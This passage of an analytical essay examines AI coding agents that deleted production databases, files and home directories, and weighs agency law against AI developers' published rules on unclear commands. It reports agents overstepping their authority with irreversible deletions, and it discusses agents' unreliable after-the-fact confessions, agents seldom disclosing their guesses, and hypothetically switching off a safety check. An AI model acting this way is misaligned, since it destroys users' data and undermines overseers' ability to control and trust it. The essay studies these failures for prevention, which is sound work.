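| Baude's notes | Not established | None reported beyond Baude's account and the agent's apology |

On the PocketOS deletion, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote on behalf of Railway, reproduces the same deletion command as Crane. The reports of the 48,000 deleted files are not independent of each other. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* relies on TechRadar.

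An agent's apology is weak evidence of why it deleted something. When a user asks for an explanation, the model writes one that fits the conversation, which by then includes the damage and often an accusation. An angry user also expects it to accept blame. The model may be able to reread its earlier steps, but it could write an equally convincing confession without knowing what led to the deletion. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". This might be true, but an agent that had checked carefully and drawn the wrong conclusion could have written the same thing.

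The PocketOS agent said in its confession that it hadn't opened Railway's documentation before deleting the volume. A complete log would show whether that was true, but it would be much less helpful for determining whether the agent really believed the deletion would affect only staging.

An explanation is more useful when readers can check it against a record. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation of how Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. The log contained a command to delete three project folders and "~/", the user's entire home directory, so anyone who knows the notation can see what destroyed the files without having to trust Claude. The log doesn't show why the agent included the home directory. It may have been a slip, in which an agent understands the user's command and the situation but writes the wrong instruction. Slips don't fit any of the four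 causes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes another possible slip, which it attributes to a "variable collision", a clash between names in a program.

### Would better interpretation have prevented the losses?

PocketOS provides the strongest case that better interpretation would have prevented a data loss. Understanding what people want includes understanding what they would refuse, and someone who orders a routine staging task hasn't agreed to lose a volume. An agent that recognised this would have reported the mismatched credentials and stopped, even if it wrongly believed that the volume belonged only to staging. The agent therefore misinterpreted its task in the broad sense that it misjudged how much authority the task gave it.

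An agent that takes a limit seriously can also discover a factual error. If it has been told to leave the original files alone, it has a reason to check whether a folder leads back to them before deleting the folder's contents. So better interpretation might have helped with the 48,000 files too, by making the agent more suspicious of its own script. It is less likely to have helped in the Opus 5 case, because the agent could not have learned from the developer's request what Prisma does to a shadow database.

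Asking also protects less against factual errors than against misreadings, because the agent's question will contain the same error. If the PocketOS agent had asked, "May I delete the staging volume to fix the credentials?", Crane might have agreed without learning that production was at risk. Similarly, *I let Claude delete my local OneDrive* describes how Claude, before the deletion, produced a table of its conclusions about which storage folder belonged to which installation. The user read the table and accepted it without checking the folders, and later judged that this supervision had been worth approximately nothing.

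A policy of choosing the narrow and reversible reading has the same weakness. It should have stopped the PocketOS agent, since deleting a volume is drastic even in staging. But an agent that thinks it is removing an old test copy, or only comparing two database structures, will already consider its action narrow.

### Permissions, backups and knowledge of the environment

A token that could only manage web addresses would have protected PocketOS's data regardless of what the agent believed or intended. Crane says Railway didn't offer tokens with such limits. A summary of Railway's account by Abdelwahab describes the token as account-scoped and says Railway wants to make it easier to choose a suitable scope, which suggests some narrower tokens existed. Either way, PocketOS had stored a much more powerful token than it knew.

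Railway had also made the same action more dangerous for programs than for people. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website, but a deletion requested by a program was immediate and permanent, according to the company's explanation quoted by Tom's Hardware. Another customer had reported losing a database around 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the documentation described such deletions as permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that PocketOS got its data back two days later.

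Will Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, goes further and blames such losses on tools rather than agents. Madden writes for Prisma and is promoting a new version that removes the shadow database and the reset command, so the argument calls for some caution. But it fits the Opus 5 incident well, because an option that empties whatever database it is given is dangerous for a tired human programmer too.

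People made this kind of mistake before agents did. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, understood that the task was to rebuild a backup copy of the database, but accidentally wiped the production database. Tokar (2026) recounts in *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* that several of GitLab's backup systems then turned out to be unusable, and that the company recovered using a staging snapshot made six hours earlier.

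Backups also made a large difference to how much people lost in 2026. Baude recovered his notes even though nobody has established why the agent deleted them. The developer who lost 48,218 files had no current copy elsewhere, so learning about the junctions afterwards did not help recover them.

In the three incidents that can be classified, limits on access, separate backups and better knowledge of the environment would have protected the data more reliably than better interpretation. But these incidents are a poor guide to how often agents misread commands. They attracted attention because the losses were sudden and obvious, whereas a speaker may not notice for months that an agent carried out I instead of D. Ji and colleagues' controlled tests, in which unclear descriptions led agents to change the wrong objects, are better evidence that misreadings happen.

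Permissions are also least useful against misreadings. Both D and I require permission to delete customer records from that table, and the permission doesn't specify which 400 the speaker meant.

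## What agency law and AI developers' rules require

If an agent deletes 1,500 accounts that the speaker wanted to keep, a court may have to decide whether the command authorised the deletion. Courts settled such disputes about employees, brokers and other human agents long before anyone gave commands to software. More recently, AI developers have published rules on how their models should handle unclear requests. Both sets of rules combine inferring what the speaker meant, asking for clarification and acting narrowly, but neither includes a formula for choosing among them.

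### What an unclear instruction authorises

In American law, the person an agent acts for is called the principal, which here means the speaker. The usual reference on what an agent is authorised to do is section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of judge-made law that the American Law Institute published in 2006 (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*). Under section 2.02, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. The extent of this authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal when it decides how to act.

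The section also defines a reasonable interpretation. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, it must use that meaning. If it doesn't know, it must interpret the word as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, anything it has notice of, and its duty of loyalty to the principal.

When the agent knows the speaker's meaning, this rule gives the same result as Grice's account. An agent that knows the office manager calls accounts "inactive" when customers stop paying must follow that usage, however odd it is. The results can differ when the agent doesn't know what the speaker meant. Suppose the speaker explained D in an email that the agent can't open, and a reasonable person who hadn't seen the email would take "Clean up the customer database" to mean F. An agent that only corrects the formatting stays within its authority, even though the speaker meant D.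 According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, an agent who acts reasonably on ambiguous instructions doesn't owe damages if the principal later rejects the result. So a lawyer can agree with Grice about what the speaker meant and still hold that the agent did nothing wrong.

If the agent has no history to go on, D and F both look defensible, but I does not. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes a comment on section 2.02 under which an agent lacks authority for an act unless it reasonably believes that the principal has consented to it. An agent told to "clean up" has little reason to believe that the speaker has consented to losing 1,500 customers. If the speaker is a privacy officer, that belief is much more reasonable. So how much an agent may do depends on what the speaker has given it reason to believe, and the law has no general rule favoring narrow readings.

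According to Desai and Riedl, the amount of detail in an instruction also helps show whether the agent's implied authority is broad or narrow. A principal who grants wide discretion may regret it later but must accept the agent's reasonable actions. This seems fair to a speaker who said "Do whatever you think best with the old accounts." It would be less fair to treat every short command as a grant of discretion, because a speaker who left out the cut-off for "old" may not have thought about it.

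An agent's authority can also change after a command is given. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes another comment on the section, which says that even an agent with clear, detailed instructions must decide what to do at the time it acts. If an agent has a standing order to delete stale accounts and then receives notice of a legal hold, it can't assume that the order still covers every account it covered before.

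### Steps that the speaker didn't mention

In Open Casebook's example, an agent told to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console. ALI's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) quotes the comment behind this rule. According to the comment, if a principal wants something done, it is natural to assume that the agent should take the necessary steps and proceed "in the usual and ordinary way".

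In the case ALI describes, homeowners hired roofers to buy and install shingles. The packaging carried the manufacturer's purchase terms, including an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The homeowners argued that they had never agreed to arbitration. The appeals court held that accepting the terms was incidental to buying the shingles, so the roofers had accepted them on the homeowners' behalf.

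A Colorado court reached the opposite result in *Fresquez v. Trinidad Inn*. A man had signed an arbitration agreement for a woman named Trujillo. He had no actual authority to sign it, because nothing she had said or done indicated that she knew about the agreement or wanted him to give up her right to a trial.

The seriousness of the consequence did not decide the cases, since both arbitration agreements would have kept somebody out of court. The homeowners had ordered a purchase, and buyers ordinarily accept the seller's terms. This is a little alarming when an agent can delete things, because an ordinary step can have serious effects that the speaker never considered.

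Authority to perform an act may not cover all of its known consequences. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a photographer lets a business manager endorse and deposit cheques, and the manager understands that the job doesn't include making other agreements. The back of one cheque states that endorsing it releases all claims against the magazine that wrote it. Open Casebook leaves students to decide whether the manager may release those claims. The better answer seems to be no, because the manager doesn't believe that the photographer has agreed to the release. An agent told to delete thirty duplicate records is in much the same position if it knows that an overnight program will then cancel the orders attached to them. The speaker's permission to delete the records doesn't show consent to the cancellations.

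The same reasoning applies to a safety check that blocks the deletion. Switching off the check may be necessary to delete the duplicates, but it isn't the usual way to delete a record, and the agent has no reason to believe the speaker would accept it. The logic of commands left open whether the agent may take such a step. The Restatement comes closer to an answer, because the agent must reasonably think the principal wants even a necessary step.

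### When a human agent has to ask

Kolt explains that an agent must infer "in a reasonable manner" what the principal wants, and that it must sometimes also seek clarification. But asking takes the principal's time and can defeat the purpose of delegating the job. There is no formula for weighing these drawbacks against the need for clarification, so a court would have to decide whether a reasonable agent would have asked.

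Desai and Riedl give an example in which an agent may reasonably go ahead. At three in the afternoon, an employer hands an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, says it's urgent, and picks up the phone. The assistant can send it overnight by FedEx for $150, UPS for $100 or the US Postal Service for $75, and chooses FedEx. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx, because the employer set a deadline without naming a service and FedEx is a common choice.

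The example is also easy, since the assistant could waste at most $75 and the employer was no longer available for questions. If an agent is told to "delete the old backup" and there are three old backups, it can't reasonably believe the speaker has consented to deleting any particular one unless the context identifies it. Otherwise, the agent has to ask or leave all three alone.

Human agents also have a duty to report. Kolt quotes section 8.11 of the Restatement, which requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know. An agent that removes the 400 duplicates and notices 1,500 inactive accounts should therefore report the inactive accounts, and it should certainly report that it had to guess what the command meant.

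### Whether these rules fit software

Few legal scholars think that courts can simply apply agency law to AI agents. An agency relationship requires the agent's consent, and Desai and Riedl point out that software can't consent. Lost pay and lawsuits, the law's main ways of controlling human agents, also don't deter it. Desai and Riedl therefore use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for technical ways to meet them, such as limits on what an agent can request from other programs. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares actual authority to a specification in computer science, with implied authority filling the gaps.

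Desai and Riedl expect software to be easier to govern than people in one respect, because a developer can require an AI agent to inform its principal and leave it little room to disobey. This is plausible if the harness produces a list of deleted records, but too optimistic if the model has to volunteer the information. The agents that Stoisser and colleagues tested hardly ever disclosed that they had guessed.

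Kolt points out that researchers can't yet reliably determine what an AI agent knows. This directly affects interpretation because section 2.02 depends on which meanings the agent knows. If the harness stored the speaker's email about duplicates but didn't retrieve it for this task, it would be odd to say that the model knew what was in the email. It would also be odd to let the company escape responsibility because its own software didn't retrieve it. A court could avoid this problem by asking what a properly designed system would have retrieved.

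Other critics question whom the agent works for. *AI agent agency* argues that the legal agent is the party that deploys the system, and that the software's loyalty is inevitably divided because trainers, hosts, providers and users all impose rules on it. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law currently lacks adequate tools for this situation. Lee's "shadow principals" are the developers who design and market agents and keep influencing them out of sight (The Regulatory Review, *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*). Lee would adapt existing duties, such as loyalty, rather than abandon agency law.

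A reviewer of Kolt's article for Jotwell doubts that it makes sense to speak of loyalty in software when the real trouble may be a sloppy prompt or bad programming. But the reviewer notes that Kolt uses agency law only to analyse the problem.

Most of these objections concern who should pay for a mistake. They are weaker objections to using section 2.02 as a standard of interpretation, because a developer can train a model to read commands as a reasonable human agent would, whether or not the model has legal duties. The objection about divided loyalty matters more, because an agent can't work out what the principal wants until it knows whose instructions count, and a developer's rule may conflict with a user's command.

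### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have written

OpenAI handles such conflicts with what it calls the chain of command. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), every instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the one with more authority. Users and developers can't override the hard rules, but they can change the defaults, which are OpenAI's best guesses about what people want when they haven't said.

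OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) distinguishes misunderstanding a task from understanding it but making mistakes in carrying it out. To avoid misunderstandings, the model should identify which actions would go wrong if it had misjudged what the user wants, and check with the user where that makes sense. To reduce the harm from mistakes, it should control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. The distinction is useful because asking the user about intent wouldn't have revealed the 614 folders that led back to the original files.

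OpenAI also expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself. In doing so, the model should balance finishing the task quickly and well against minimising irreversible actions, keeping its actions in proportion to the objective and avoiding bad surprises. These considerations cover most of what goes into an expected-loss calculation, but OpenAI doesn't say how to weight them.

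Anthropic published the current form of Claude's constitution on 21 January 2026. Mor, Abend and colleagues describe it in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* as an 84-page document written primarily for Claude, whereas OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people. Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons and rely on broad principles, because a model may apply a specific rule badly in an unforeseen situation. It accepts that specific rules are more predictable and easier to test, and keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially serious matters.

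The January constitution warns Claude against reading requests too literally or too liberally, and tells it to consider their underlying goals and unstated standards. In long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting for a person, such as by making its choices clear and reversible. It should take special care before a destructive action, since that is when stopping for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

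Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above completing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule, THE Journal reported in September 2026 in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Two commands show how much these rules have in common. In one, the speaker asks for all the phone numbers in the same style but doesn't say which style, and the agent can save the old values. In the other, the speaker says "Delete the old backup" and three backups fit the description. None of the texts discusses these exact commands, so the table gives the most natural application of each text.

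| Rules | Phone numbers, with the old values saved | Old backup, with three that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law | Use the company's usual style | Ask, since the agent can't reasonably believe the speaker consented to any one deletion |
| Model Spec | Fill in the missing detail and finish the job | Ask, since the deletion depends on a guess about intent and is irreversible |
| Claude's constitution | Choose a style and make the choice easy to see and reverse | Stop for confirmation before deleting anything |
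| Microsoft's draft | The ranking doesn't decide it, as no rule blocks the work | Leave the backups alone if a rule requires approval and nobody has given it |

Suppose a safety check blocks the deletion of the 400 duplicates at midnight, while the speaker is asleep. Microsoft's draft requires the agent to leave the job unfinished if the agent can finish it only by getting round the check. But it may be unclear what counts as getting round it. Moving the duplicates to a recoverable table could be a sensible precaution or exactly what the check was meant to prevent.

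If no check exists and the agent is merely unsure whether the speaker meant D or F, the draft's ranking gives much less guidance. An agent following the Model Spec has to weigh finishing the job by morning against the risk of a bad surprise. One following Claude's constitution has to judge whether removing exact copies is destructive enough to justify waiting. Either agent could defensibly move the duplicates and report where they are, or wait until morning.

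### Rules of interpretation also need interpreting

One objection to all these texts is that they are underspecified themselves. If an agent doesn't know what "clean up" requires, it may not help to tell it to act reasonably, ask when appropriate and avoid reading instructions too liberally. Someone has to interpret those words too, and, as in Kripke's puzzle, any rule added to explain them would also need interpreting.

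OpenAI replies that written principles are only part of the system. It compares the Model Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings to settle particular ones. So it adds worked examples to its principles, usually a hard request with one response that follows the Spec and one that doesn't. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. Such an example settles one point near a boundary without defining the whole boundary. If it is still unclear how to apply the Spec, the goals in its introduction should help, much as a speaker's purpose helps an agent choose between D and F.

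This is a good reply to the claim that vague rules can't guide behaviour at all. Courts have used "reasonable" for centuries, and later courts can learn something about what "incidental" covers from the case of the shingles. But the examples are few, and they help least with cases unlike any of them. Examples about deleting duplicates might not make it any clearer what to do about the first account under legal hold. OpenAI acknowledges that training can't cover every situation, and that a model may give the right responses in training for the wrong reasons.

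Training also gives speakers less to consult than precedent does. A court that decides what "incidental" covers publishes its reasons, so anyone can read them before hiring a roofer. What a model learns in training about what counts as "too liberal" is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody can look it up there. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* argues that because much of Claude's constitution is deliberately vague, a great deal depends on how Anthropic trains Claude to follow it, and that Anthropic should publish more about that process.

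More specific rules would be easier to look up, but they can fail badly. "Never delete a file without asking" would protect the three backups, but it would also leave an infected file in place while a virus spread. Anthropic's preference for judgement is reasonable in such cases, but it means that a speaker mostly has to test the agent to learn how it handles unclear commands.

### Whether models follow the rules

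OpenAI doesn't claim that its models fully follow the Model Spec. It tries to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of what its models do, so some failures are to be expected. It has also released tests that cover as many of the Spec's requirements as possible, with a few examples of each. It reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones and thinks that most of this is real, though a small part arises because OpenAI tested older models against rules it wrote after training them. A few examples per requirement can show that a model understands a rule in typical cases, but not how it handles unusual ones.

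Other tests give mixed results. Both OpenAI and Anthropic want models to take more care when an action is harder to undo. Liu and colleagues found little sign that models hold back more when a mistake would do more harm. In OpenAI's workplace tests, however, the confirmation policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's unintended outcomes. This is fairly direct evidence that written instructions can make a model more careful. But Sol received the policy as extra instructions, so the result doesn't show how well models follow rules they learned in training.

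The effect of a document like Claude's constitution is even harder to determine. If a new model asks before deleting the old backup, it may do so because Anthropic trained it on the constitution, because it is more capable, or because it had more practice at similar tasks. To help separate these causes, *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better* suggests training an older model, Claude 3 Opus, on one section of the constitution and seeing whether a particular fault becomes less common. Researchers could use the same method for unclear commands by training two copies of a model, one without the passages on interpretation and destructive actions, and then telling both to delete the old backup.
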